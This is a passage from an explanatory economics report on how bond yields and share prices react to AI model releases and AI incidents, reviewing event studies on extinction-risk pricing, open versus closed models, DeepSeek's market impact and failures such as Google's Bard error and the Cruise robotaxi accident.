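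Yields did not rise around "slower" releases, although one would also expect that if investors and Metaculus forecasters read the news in the same way. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news, and point to a second Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Around the 13 "slower" releases, the forecast probability fell once, rose three times and otherwise did not change, with an average gain of 0.5 percentage points. Around the 17 "faster" releases, it rose by 1.3 points on average. A model that made forecasters push back one milestone could therefore still leave them slightly more confident about AI overall.

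That is plausible, but almost all the evidence for it comes from 2022 and 2023. By the fall of 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95% and had little room to move, so it provides almost no evidence about most of the releases in the sample.

### What investors would have to believe

Extinction beliefs alone can't explain the falls, because a change in them would have left the ratio of Treasury to TIPS prices where it was. Andrews and Farboodi measured the ratio as

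$$\frac{V^{\text{Treasury}}}{V^{\text{TIPS}}}=\left(\frac{1+y^{\text{Treasury}}}{1+y^{\text{TIPS}}}\right)^{-h}$$

for bonds due in $h$ years. It rose around releases at long maturities, significantly at the 10% level from nine years onward and more strongly beyond that. Ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, most simply because investors expected less inflation in the distant future. The same reasoning applies to a falling chance of unlimited abundance. A lower chance of either ending could still have contributed to the part of the fall that both kinds of bond share.

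To estimate how much beliefs changed, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the interest rates investors can lock in today for future loans. They looked at real rates on loans that start in ten years and last one to ten years. In their model, lower expected growth and a lower annual chance of an extreme outcome each reduce all these rates by the same amount. More uncertainty about long-run growth reduces the rates on longer loans more, because a mistake about the growth rate compounds.

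Bond yields fell across maturities by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. Longer-term yields did not fall significantly more than the rest, so growth uncertainty appears to have played little role. With $\gamma=2$, the drop corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, or some mixture of the two.

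Rising fear of extinction would have the opposite effect. Under this model, the average release led investors either to expect less growth or to think an ending of any kind, good or bad, was less likely.

The implied changes are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Investors' annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it would have had to start at least that high, which is about a one in four chance over a decade. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without that risk it would have been well below zero. The other reading is not much easier to accept, because investors would have lowered their expectations of annual growth by 1.47 percentage points during an investment boom.

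Other news may have pushed beliefs back between releases. In 2026, the bond manager PIMCO reported that the real rate for five-year lending starting five years ahead had fallen by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 release days since January 2023. The rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on all the other days combined. PIMCO gives no placebo test, but the contrast is a reason not to treat release-day moves as a summary of what investors think about AI.

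Borrowing by AI companies may explain part of the difference. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) expects data centers to need large and persistent financing, and examines how this adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors must absorb. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the extra yield on many large AI borrowers' bonds has risen since the fall of 2025, which makes those bonds less similar to Treasuries and so less direct competitors.

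### Fear of a disaster that people survive

Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors and a solvent government would lower yields. In the earlier example, a 1% annual chance of consumption halving lowered the safe rate by about three percentage points. At that rate, a release that added only about 0.03 percentage points to the annual chance of such a disaster would produce the whole 0.098-point fall. The test for growth uncertainty can't rule this out, because a constant annual chance of disaster lowers all forward rates equally.

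Other prices give this reading little support. Fear of a survivable disaster should usually lower share prices and raise the extra yield that companies pay to borrow. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly tracked their placebo averages, departing from them significantly only for brief periods early in the window. The extra yield on corporate bonds narrowed slightly around "faster" releases, though not significantly, and widened around "slower" ones. If investors saw AI progress as a threat to the economy, it should have moved the opposite way in each case.

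The share-price evidence, however, is weak. A stock index can easily move several percent in twelve weeks for unrelated reasons, enough to hide a loss of 1% or 2%. According to MIT Sloan, the earlier version of the study found that the S&P 500 rose modestly around releases. The later version no longer finds this.

### Open and closed models

The choice of releases also matters. The four labs keep their flagship models closed, so users can reach them only through the company's service or a partner's. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI to an earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi sample, for a total of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

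Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When the two groups were pooled, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the two groups, 27 to 30 basis points, is the best-supported result, with a p-value below 0.01. The rise around open releases is less certain. Its p-values range from 0.04 to 0.08, and in some of the placebo tests it was indistinguishable from the general trend in yields.

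If releases have no effect when pooled, the cumulative change in beliefs may also be close to zero, which would remove the implausible totals above. But it is odd that two versions of much the same technology move yields in opposite directions. Björkegren checked whether other differences between the models could explain this, but found no consistent effect of a model's Arena score, its distance from the best model at the time, or, among open models, whether a Chinese lab built it.

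Whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later made no clear difference either, which conflicts with the split that Andrews and Farboodi found. The most likely reason is that open and closed releases offset each other. Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates show a larger fall in yields when forecasts of general AI moved earlier, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, the falls around "faster" releases remained but became less significant.

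Critics argue that open models pose a particular control risk because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't fix flaws in copies they no longer control. If investors thought open releases made human extinction more likely, yields would rise after them, as Björkegren's estimates suggest they did. But 30-year TIPS yields rose by only 7 to 9 basis points, much less than ordinary Treasury yields. A higher chance of extinction would have raised both by about the same amount, so it can't fully explain the rise here either.

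The rest of the rise in yields has simpler explanations. Björkegren cites estimates that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones, so investors might expect them to spread quickly and lift growth. Many more companies might also borrow to build their own systems. A fall in share prices would have suggested that yields rose because of fear rather than expected growth. Shares of US technology companies may have fallen around open releases, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

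### Rival explanations for falling yields

Several economists think yields could fall because investors have become more optimistic about AI. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that good news about AI makes the government better able to pay its debts, because faster economic growth raises tax revenue but not most spending. According to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in the paper, productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower over a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

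By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced this in, although the same article later gives the figure as 101. In their sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. Using the 70-basis-point figure, investors would only have to raise their expectations of annual growth by about 0.013 percentage points to explain that fall. This is a much smaller change in beliefs than the standard model requires, and it is upward, as one would expect after an impressive release.

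The estimate depends heavily on what future governments do. Kung and colleagues calculate that the surpluses of the next 30 years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so the whole value of the debt depends on surpluses after 2055. Congress could also use the gains to cut taxes, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. AI might create new costs too. Bove (2026) describes a working paper by Brookings and Federal Reserve economists in which AI could reduce the US deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of that.

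If government debt alone had become safer, Treasury yields should have fallen more than corporate yields. Andrews and Farboodi found no such widening of the gap between the two around "faster" releases. The price of insurance against a US default also mostly tracked its placebo average. That insurance doesn't cover the risk that a government short of money lets inflation erode its debts, which matters more for a country that borrows in its own currency. But a lower risk of inflation can't explain why yields also fell on TIPS, which are indexed to inflation.

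Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, emphasizes saving instead. In his model AI shifts income toward people who own capital, and they save more as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is

$$R=\frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where $W$ is the wealth of capital owners, $\rho$ is their impatience and $\theta$ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With $\rho$ at 4% and $\theta W$ at 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth triples, it falls to 1%.

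Caballero reads the fall in long-term yields around releases as consistent with this. But in his model, interest rates also rise during the investment boom before settling at the lower level, so good news about AI should raise short-maturity real yields and lower distant forward rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at the short end around "faster" releases, and the shortest bond they study matures in two years. That is hard to reconcile with Caballero's account of the transition unless investors expect the boom to end almost at once.

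In Maresca's model of unequal gains, yields can fall at every maturity, but the effect is small even when growth speeds up dramatically, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces. The extra return investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A higher required return lowers share prices while the prospect of larger profits raises them, so a stock index that barely moves is consistent with the model but is hardly evidence for it.

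PIMCO offers a simpler version in which households save more because they fear for their jobs. It estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long-term bonds. That fits greater demand for safe assets, but PIMCO points out that better government finances could also lower the term premium.

The contrast between open and closed models favors the explanations based on who gains. An open model spreads the benefits more widely than a closed one, which keeps more of the profit within a few companies and their shareholders. If yields fall because gains go to the wealthy, an open release should lower them less, and might even raise them. The tax explanation fits the contrast less well, since productivity gains from open models are taxable too. This argument depends on Björkegren's estimate for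 open releases, which is the least certain part of his results.

Foreign bonds could provide another test. If the main cause is American tax revenue, US yields should fall more around releases than those of other safe governments whose budgets gain less from AI. If the main cause is wealthy savers looking for safe assets, yields should fall in many countries at once. Household data could then help separate Caballero's account from Maresca's. In Caballero's account, wealthy savers would buy more safe assets after a release, while in Maresca's model the extra demand would come from people who own few shares and expect AI to leave them worse off.

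## Share prices after news of new AI capabilities

Share prices can show which companies investors expect to gain from better AI and which they expect to lose, while bond yields reflect the whole economy. The first studies looked at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which quickly made generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) a mainstream subject.

### ChatGPT and the cost of labor

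Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied whether the release of ChatGPT helped companies whose employees do the kind of work it can do. They used O*NET, a US government database that divides each occupation into tasks, about 22 on average. They gave all 19,265 task descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked whether a tool like ChatGPT would cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality. The model could answer no, yes already, yes with further software built around the model, or yes if the model could also process images.

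The researchers combined these scores by occupation. They then used millions of public employee profiles, on sites such as LinkedIn, to work out each company's mix of occupations, and from that mix calculated a score for the company.

Next they sorted companies into five groups by score and measured the return on a portfolio they called "Artificial Minus Human", which buys shares in the most exposed group and bets against the least exposed. In the two weeks after the release it earned about 0.4% a day, or 5% in total, according to a later version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues. By the end of March 2023 the gain was over 9%.

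The daily gap was about the same among companies within the same industry, so a general rise in technology shares can't explain it. Publishing and computing companies gained, while finance and transportation companies lost. Within finance, the more exposed companies still did better than the less exposed ones. In real estate and rental, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors thought new competitors would use AI to displace the existing firms.

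A company can profit from exposure by replacing some of its workers with cheaper software or by using the new tools to help its workers get more done. The 2023 version did not settle which of these investors expected. The later version examined hiring and profits after the release and found support for replacement. If so, part of shareholders' gain was income that workers stood to lose.

The gap kept widening for several weeks, which is a little strange because prices should react quickly to public news. Investors may have needed time to work out what ChatGPT meant for a business such as an insurance company. Or something else that winter may have favored the same companies. It is hard to tell from only one event.

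### Data breaches and lawsuits

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for a downside in the same two weeks. They used MSCI's environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release as a rough measure of how well a company manages risks such as data breaches. They left out technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than firms that build it.

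From one trading day before the release to ten days after, the worst-rated fifth of companies had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −2.9%, against about +1.0% for the best-rated fifth. After controls for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics, the worst-rated fifth still did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth. Among the better-rated companies, returns varied little with rating.

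To check that this was related to AI, Ceccarelli and Wang built their own measure of exposure to it. A company counts as highly exposed if it is above the median on three measures: growth since 2010 in the share of its staff with AI skills, the workforce score from Eisfeldt and colleagues, and the amount of data it owns that AI could use. About 17% of companies qualify. Those with poor ESG ratings did 4.8 points worse than others. Once the regression accounts for the combination of high exposure and a poor rating, the ESG rating alone no longer has a significant effect.

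Their model treats AI harm as a rare, sudden loss. The probability that company $i$ suffers one is

$$p_i=p_0+\eta\,z_i(1-s_i)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the risk without AI, $z_i$ is how much AI the company uses, $s_i$ is how well it manages social risks (from 0 to 1), and $\eta$ is how dangerous investors think badly managed AI is. A company with $s_i=0$ bears the full extra risk. At $s_i=0.5$ it bears a quarter of it, so most of the benefit of good management comes from not being terrible. That matches the returns, although one could choose a curve to fit almost any such pattern.

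Only the social part of the three-part rating had a significant link to returns. Within that part, scores for privacy and data security and for staff development were linked to returns. Anti-corruption scores were also linked to returns. When researchers test this many sub-scores, a few will look important by chance, but privacy is at least one they would have predicted.

Ceccarelli and Wang argue that investors demanded a higher return for bearing these risks, rather than expecting lower profits. They note that analysts did not cut their earnings forecasts more for badly rated companies, but this is weak evidence, because an analyst forecasting next year's most likely earnings may ignore a rare disaster. Their other evidence is that, for badly rated companies, options that pay out only after a very large fall in the share price became more expensive relative to options that pay out after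 a smaller one. This result just misses the usual 5% significance level, and the effect was no stronger among companies that used a lot of AI. The researchers point out that usable option prices were available for fewer companies, which makes such a difference harder to detect.

The dangers in the study are data breaches, discrimination suits, AI-generated misinformation and claims over faulty products, none of which requires a loss of control over AI.

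### Shares that rise when AI use grows

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 65 model releases between March 2024 and March 2026. They measured exposure by looking at which shares tend to rise when people use AI more, rather than by judging which jobs AI can do.

Their usage data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users into a single index, the AI factor. Every week they fitted this equation to each share's previous 13 weeks of returns:

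$$r_{i,\tau}=\alpha_i+\beta_i^{AI}AI_\tau+\beta_i^{m}r_{m,\tau}+\varepsilon_{i,\tau}$$

Here $r_{i,\tau}$ is the return on share $i$ in week $\tau$, $AI_\tau$ is the AI factor, and $r_{m,\tau}$ is the return on the market. Both returns are measured above the safe interest rate. The coefficient $\beta_i^{AI}$ is the share's AI beta. In weeks when AI use grows quickly, a share with a positive AI beta tends to do better than expected from its usual relationship with the market.

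Thirteen weeks is very little data for estimating three numbers, and some of the results look odd. AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest average AI beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The chipmaker AMD was also near the bottom. Sorting shares into five groups of about 680 averages out much of this noise.

The table shows how much the highest-beta group outperformed the lowest-beta group from the day of a release to five trading days later. "Frontier" releases are those by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The five-factor model extends the market model by also removing returns linked to a company's size, how cheap its shares are, its profitability and its investment. Momentum is the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. T-statistics are in parentheses.

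| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Before any adjustment, high-beta shares clearly did better around frontier releases. The evidence is weaker in all the adjusted rows, and the last two are not significant at the 5% level. Borri and colleagues describe the response to other releases as more muted, but the gap between the two columns could easily be due to chance. In the market-model row, the gap is about 0.5 points, and the t-statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 if the two sets of releases are independent.

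The gap also starts before frontier releases. It reaches about 3.5% over the period from five days before a release to ten days after. Investors may have been expecting the releases, or the shares may already have been rising for other reasons.

High-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 0.60% a week over the whole sample, and by 0.34% in weeks without a frontier release. A gain of 0.60% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which is far too much to be a normal reward for risk. Two years of unexpectedly good news about AI seem a more natural explanation, and Borri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

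If investors wanted high-beta shares as insurance against AI progress, they would have accepted lower returns on them, but those shares earned more. This is only mild evidence against widespread fear of AI progress, because two years of good surprises could have hidden a negative premium.

### When better AI hurts AI companies

Advances in AI can hurt the companies that supply it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4.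 Investors reacted to DeepSeek's figure, although it left out earlier research and later analyses questioned the company's claims.

If labs can train excellent models this cheaply, they may need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Other chipmakers' shares fell by double-digit percentages, according to Nusca (2025) in Fortune. Nvidia's drop was unusual, since its shares mostly tracked their placebo average around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

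The fall came a week after the release, once people had started using R1 and outside analysts had examined it. A two-day event window would have missed it.

In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It was also close to the best models available, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares price changes around the two releases:

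| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The stock indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but the biggest losers in 2025 were companies that sell chips, while in 2026 they were MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs whose main business is selling models that compete directly with Kimi K3. Shares of Alibaba, which also has a large AI lab, barely moved, presumably because it has many other ways to make money. Taboga concludes that releases like these shift profits from one part of the AI industry to another rather than destroying them.

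These price changes are not adjusted for market movements or other news. The July window also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The chip sell-off of January 2025 is easier to attribute to the release of R1, because even a share with a beta of two would normally fall only 3% when the S&P 500 falls 1.5%. Investors may still have drawn the wrong conclusion, since demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after the release.

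### The sell-offs of February 2026

On February 23, during the "AI scare trade" of early 2026, IBM's shares had their steepest daily drop since 2000. The trigger was Anthropic's statement that its AI could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and insurers still depend on. IBM and several consulting firms earn money by maintaining and replacing such systems.

Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked IBM first among the largest US companies for workforce exposure to AI. In 2022, such exposure was generally good for a company's share price. In 2023, IBM said it would stop hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI might do. A company that sells its employees' labor gains when AI makes that labor cheaper, but only until its customers can use the same AI instead of hiring the company. A measure of exposure based on tasks alone doesn't show which effect will be larger.

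Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measured the wider reaction with 31 companies:

- eight that sell services connected with old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant
- sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on such systems
- seven software and infrastructure companies for comparison, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe

He measured abnormal returns against the average of the third group rather than the whole market. Over the three trading days centered on February 24, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.4% for the service companies and −2.6% for the financial companies. An Anthropic webinar on January 27 about using AI in service work had coincided with a smaller fall of 2.2% for the service companies.

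The fall in bank and insurance shares is puzzling, because companies that own old systems should benefit if AI makes those systems cheaper to replace. Gong also tried a window that begins on February 24, one day later than the main one. In that window the financial companies rose 0.3% and the service companies fell only 0.9%, so nearly all of both groups' losses came on February 23, the day IBM's shares fell.

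Investors had other worries besides COBOL around then. Gulf Times blamed a fall in the S&P 500 at the end of February on a research memo that forecast an economic crisis caused by AI. If AI puts well-paid office workers out of work, some will stop repaying their loans and spend less on their credit cards. That would hurt banks and card companies even if their own computers became cheaper to run. The same worry may have moved share prices around March 5, when Anthropic published a report on AI and the labor market. The financial companies fell 3.1%, while the service companies hardly moved. Gong suggests instead that investors were thinking about the cost to financial firms of reorganizing around AI, which is also possible.

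Gong calls his results exploratory, and they are fragile. After he controlled for how often companies mentioned old systems in their official filings and whether they were financial firms, service companies' returns were 2.6 points lower (t = −1.95). That calculation treats the 31 companies as independent, but their shares tend to move together, so the true uncertainty is larger. How often a company mentioned old systems barely predicted its return.

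The comparison group is also a problem because Salesforce and Adobe sell software that AI agents might replace. Subtracting their returns hides any loss they shared with the service companies. The method can show that investors expected AI to hurt IBM and its competitors more than other software companies, but it can't show how much they expected it to hurt the industry.

### Could fear of losing control explain these moves?

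Differences in how much companies would gain or lose if AI works can explain all of these moves. Employers save on wages, chipmakers lose if models need less computing power, and consultants lose if their clients can do the job with AI. Fear that AI might escape human control would probably affect companies more evenly. For such a fear to explain the reaction to DeepSeek, investors would have to believe that uncontrolled AI threatened Nvidia but not Meta, whose shares rose.

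Investors' fear of extinction could still have been too small to detect. These comparisons cancel out any loss that all companies share, so the market as a whole is a better measure. Around DeepSeek R1, world shares fell 0.9%. In the earlier example of a share worth 25 times its dividend, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual extinction risk lowered the price by 2.4%. So even if extinction fears had caused the entire 0.9% fall, investors would have raised their estimate of the annual risk by only about 0.04 points. Much of the fall clearly had another cause, since Nvidia alone had been worth about $3.5 trillion. But ordinary market movements could hide an increase of 0.04 points on almost any day.

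The best candidate for a reaction to control risk in these studies came after OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The event involved no new AI capability, but press reports attributed it to disagreements over safety and the pace of development. Ceccarelli and Wang repeated their ESG comparison over the three days around his removal. The worst-rated companies did 0.8 points worse than those in the middle, a difference not quite significant at the 5% level. The link between ratings and returns was significantly stronger among companies that used a lot of AI.

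Ceccarelli and Wang think the episode drew investors' attention to the risks of AI. But it also put OpenAI's survival in doubt for a few days, because many of its employees threatened to resign before the board reinstated Altman. Companies that relied on OpenAI's models had reason to worry about losing them. That would explain why heavy users of AI suffered, but it less easily explains why badly rated ones suffered most. Even if Ceccarelli and Wang are right, their result concerns how well non-technology companies handle matters such as privacy and product safety. A test for control risk would need ratings of how well companies can monitor, restrict and shut down the AI systems they use.

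## Share prices after AI failures at listed companies

When a company's AI product fails in an ordinary way, the fall in the company's share price roughly reflects what investors expect the failure to cost. That gives a baseline for judging whether control incidents worry them more. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Share prices fell more at small companies than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after earlier ones. Inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by safety failures, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment.

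Share prices probably fall more at small companies because the same loss is a larger share of their value. A $50 million lawsuit would cost a $1 billion company 5% of its value and a $1 trillion company 0.005%. It is harder to explain why the falls have grown over time. Companies may now use AI in more important parts of their business, or journalists may have stopped reporting minor failures.

Inaccuracy, which makes a product less useful to customers, hurt share prices more than safety failures did. This may suggest that investors don't worry mainly about AI harming people, but the evidence is weak because the types of failure may have differed in how serious they were and which companies they involved.

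In *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, an undergraduate thesis, Chinchankar (2022) also found no consistent share price reaction to news related to AI unfairness. The events included Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing terms associated with women, complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits, and the forced departure from Google of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The method could easily have missed a reaction, because it averaged the abnormal returns of ten large technology companies for each event. A 2% loss at Amazon alone would have lowered the average by just 0.2 percentage points. The ten companies fell by an average of 1.46% over two days around Gebru's departure, but they regained 1.23% the next day.

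### An average loss of 21% at five financial firms

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US firms and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. The financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The five firms' average loss is far larger than those in studies of cyberattacks, which are typically closer to 1%.

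In a sample of five, one firm can greatly change the average. If four firms had cumulative abnormal returns (CARs) of −5% and the fifth had one of −85.2%, the average would be −21.04%, far below the typical firm's −5%.

A longer event window also makes an average CAR harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose that the part of each firm's daily return that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2%, and that the five firms' returns are independent. Over three days, the standard error of their average CAR is 2% × √3 / √5, or about 1.5%. A result of −21% would then be more than 13 standard errors from zero, so chance could not explain it. Over 60 days, the standard error grows to 6.9%, and the same result is only three standard errors from zero. If those 60 days fall in a banking panic that triples the daily standard deviation, the standard error is about 21%, and the result could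 easily be chance.

Other news is a particular problem for banks because the market model subtracts movements in the whole market, but not a panic that mostly affects banks. If a bank had an AI incident shortly before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the model could have greatly overstated the loss the incident caused.

Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, but a firm already short of money might have spent less on testing its software, and its shares could have fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to AI.

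The industry lost only 0.13%, and the five firms' own losses could explain all of that. If the industry average includes the five firms, and they make up 0.6% of its value, a 21% loss at those firms would lower the average by about 0.13%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that investors saw the incidents as a warning about AI in finance generally.

### What incident databases can add

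Public databases now list thousands of AI incidents, which should make larger event studies possible. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these databases and counts 9,001 incidents since 2016. It cites a 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, which found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. This is what one would expect if only surprises move prices.

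Company size could also explain it. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk appeared in company filings. A single incident barely changes the value of companies that large, whatever they have disclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues list stock returns as a subject for future research, and the evidence on prices from these databases is still limited.

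Most of the incidents have no share price to study, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involve no company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from one database to 21 US-listed companies, but Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them. An event study of this sample would mostly measure how the shares of four very large companies behave. It would also miss failures that companies fixed quietly, because the database relies on media reports.

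Companies' own reports provide little of the missing information. Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies specifically disclosed only four of the 307 incidents in their main SEC filings over the following year. Alfi and Cone (2026) note in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody consistently tracks the financial cost of AI incidents.

Researchers also need to know when investors learned of an incident, which a database may not record. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings from both before and after the event. They dated 1,036 of these by when the harm began and the other 865 by the date under which a database listed them. Either date may be fine for comparing an incident with annual reports, but an event study that uses it could measure the price change on the wrong day.

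### A robotaxi accident and a failed house-buying business

An accident involving Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows why the choice of event date matters. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The dragging became widely known only on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. An event window around October 2 would have missed this news.

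GM's shares fell about 2% on October 24, while the S&P 500 rose slightly. But GM also withdrew its profit forecast that day because of a strike, and the union extended the strike to one of GM's most profitable factories. The strike could explain the whole fall.

Cruise then stopped its driverless service and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Chincholikar and Chawla put the reported financial impact at about $478 million, a little over 1% of GM's market value at the time. On November 29, GM's shares rose about 9% after the company announced a $10 billion share buyback and said it would spend less on Cruise. The buyback was probably the main reason for the rise. But Cruise had been losing a lot of money, so shareholders may also have welcomed the spending cut, even though it made future profits from driverless taxis less likely.

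Shares in Zillow, a US property website, fell much further, although its failure injured no one. Zillow had been buying houses at prices its algorithms helped set, and in November 2021 it announced that it would close this business after paying too much for many of them. Chincholikar and Chawla give a reported impact of about $304 million. The shares fell about 25% the next day, costing shareholders several billion dollars, presumably because they had expected the business to earn large profits. The two cases suggest that a share price reaction depends much more on how important the failed system was to the company's profits than on how badly it hurt people.

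### Alphabet and the Bard demonstration

The best-known share price fall after an AI error was at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in February 2023. Google had just announced Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. An advertisement showed Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

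DigitalDefynd's *Top 40 AI Disasters*, apparently referring to this case, attributes the loss to a single hallucinated answer (a falsehood that an AI system presents as fact). The fall was too large to be ordinary noise. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day, so assuming a beta of one, the abnormal return was −6.6%. If Alphabet's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.5%, that is more than four standard deviations. But this calculation can't show which piece of news caused the fall, and there was plenty of other news about Google that week.

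On February 7, Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used technology from OpenAI. Google held its own AI event in Paris the next day, and many viewers found it disappointing. Investors could therefore have sold Alphabet's shares because they thought Google was falling behind, even if nobody had noticed the telescope error.

The size of Alphabet's measured loss depends on the window. Its shares beat the S&P 500 by about three percentage points on February 7 and trailed it by 3.5 points on February 9. The cumulative abnormal return is about −10% over February 8 and 9, but about −7% if February 7 is included. The shorter window is better for measuring the effect of the error. There is a good case for including February 7 when measuring how the whole contest with Microsoft changed Alphabet's value, although investors' hopes for the Paris event may have raised the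 price that day.

The error was more worrying as a failure of quality than of safety. Google had apparently not checked its own advertisement, and people who don't trust its answers may search elsewhere. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, so even a small loss of users to Microsoft would be expensive. The error was a safety failure only in a loose sense, because it harmed nobody and people who had used ChatGPT already knew that chatbots make things up.

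About a week after Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing, journalists reported that the demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures in summaries of companies' financial results. Microsoft's shares did not fall by a comparable amount. If investors had been worried about AI systems producing falsehoods, they should have sold both companies' shares. But Alphabet had a dominant search business to lose, while Microsoft had a small one and hoped to gain users.

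This comparison suggests that most of the $100 billion reflected lower expected profits from search rather than concern about unsafe AI. It is imperfect, though, because search was a small part of Microsoft's business and the second set of errors may have surprised investors less.

### Why losses usually stay with one company

The model by Ceccarelli and Wang includes sudden losses but no matching gains, because events such as data breaches don't benefit a company. Companies that manage social risks badly have these losses more often and lose more each time. The costs include fines, repairs, lawsuits and damage to reputation.

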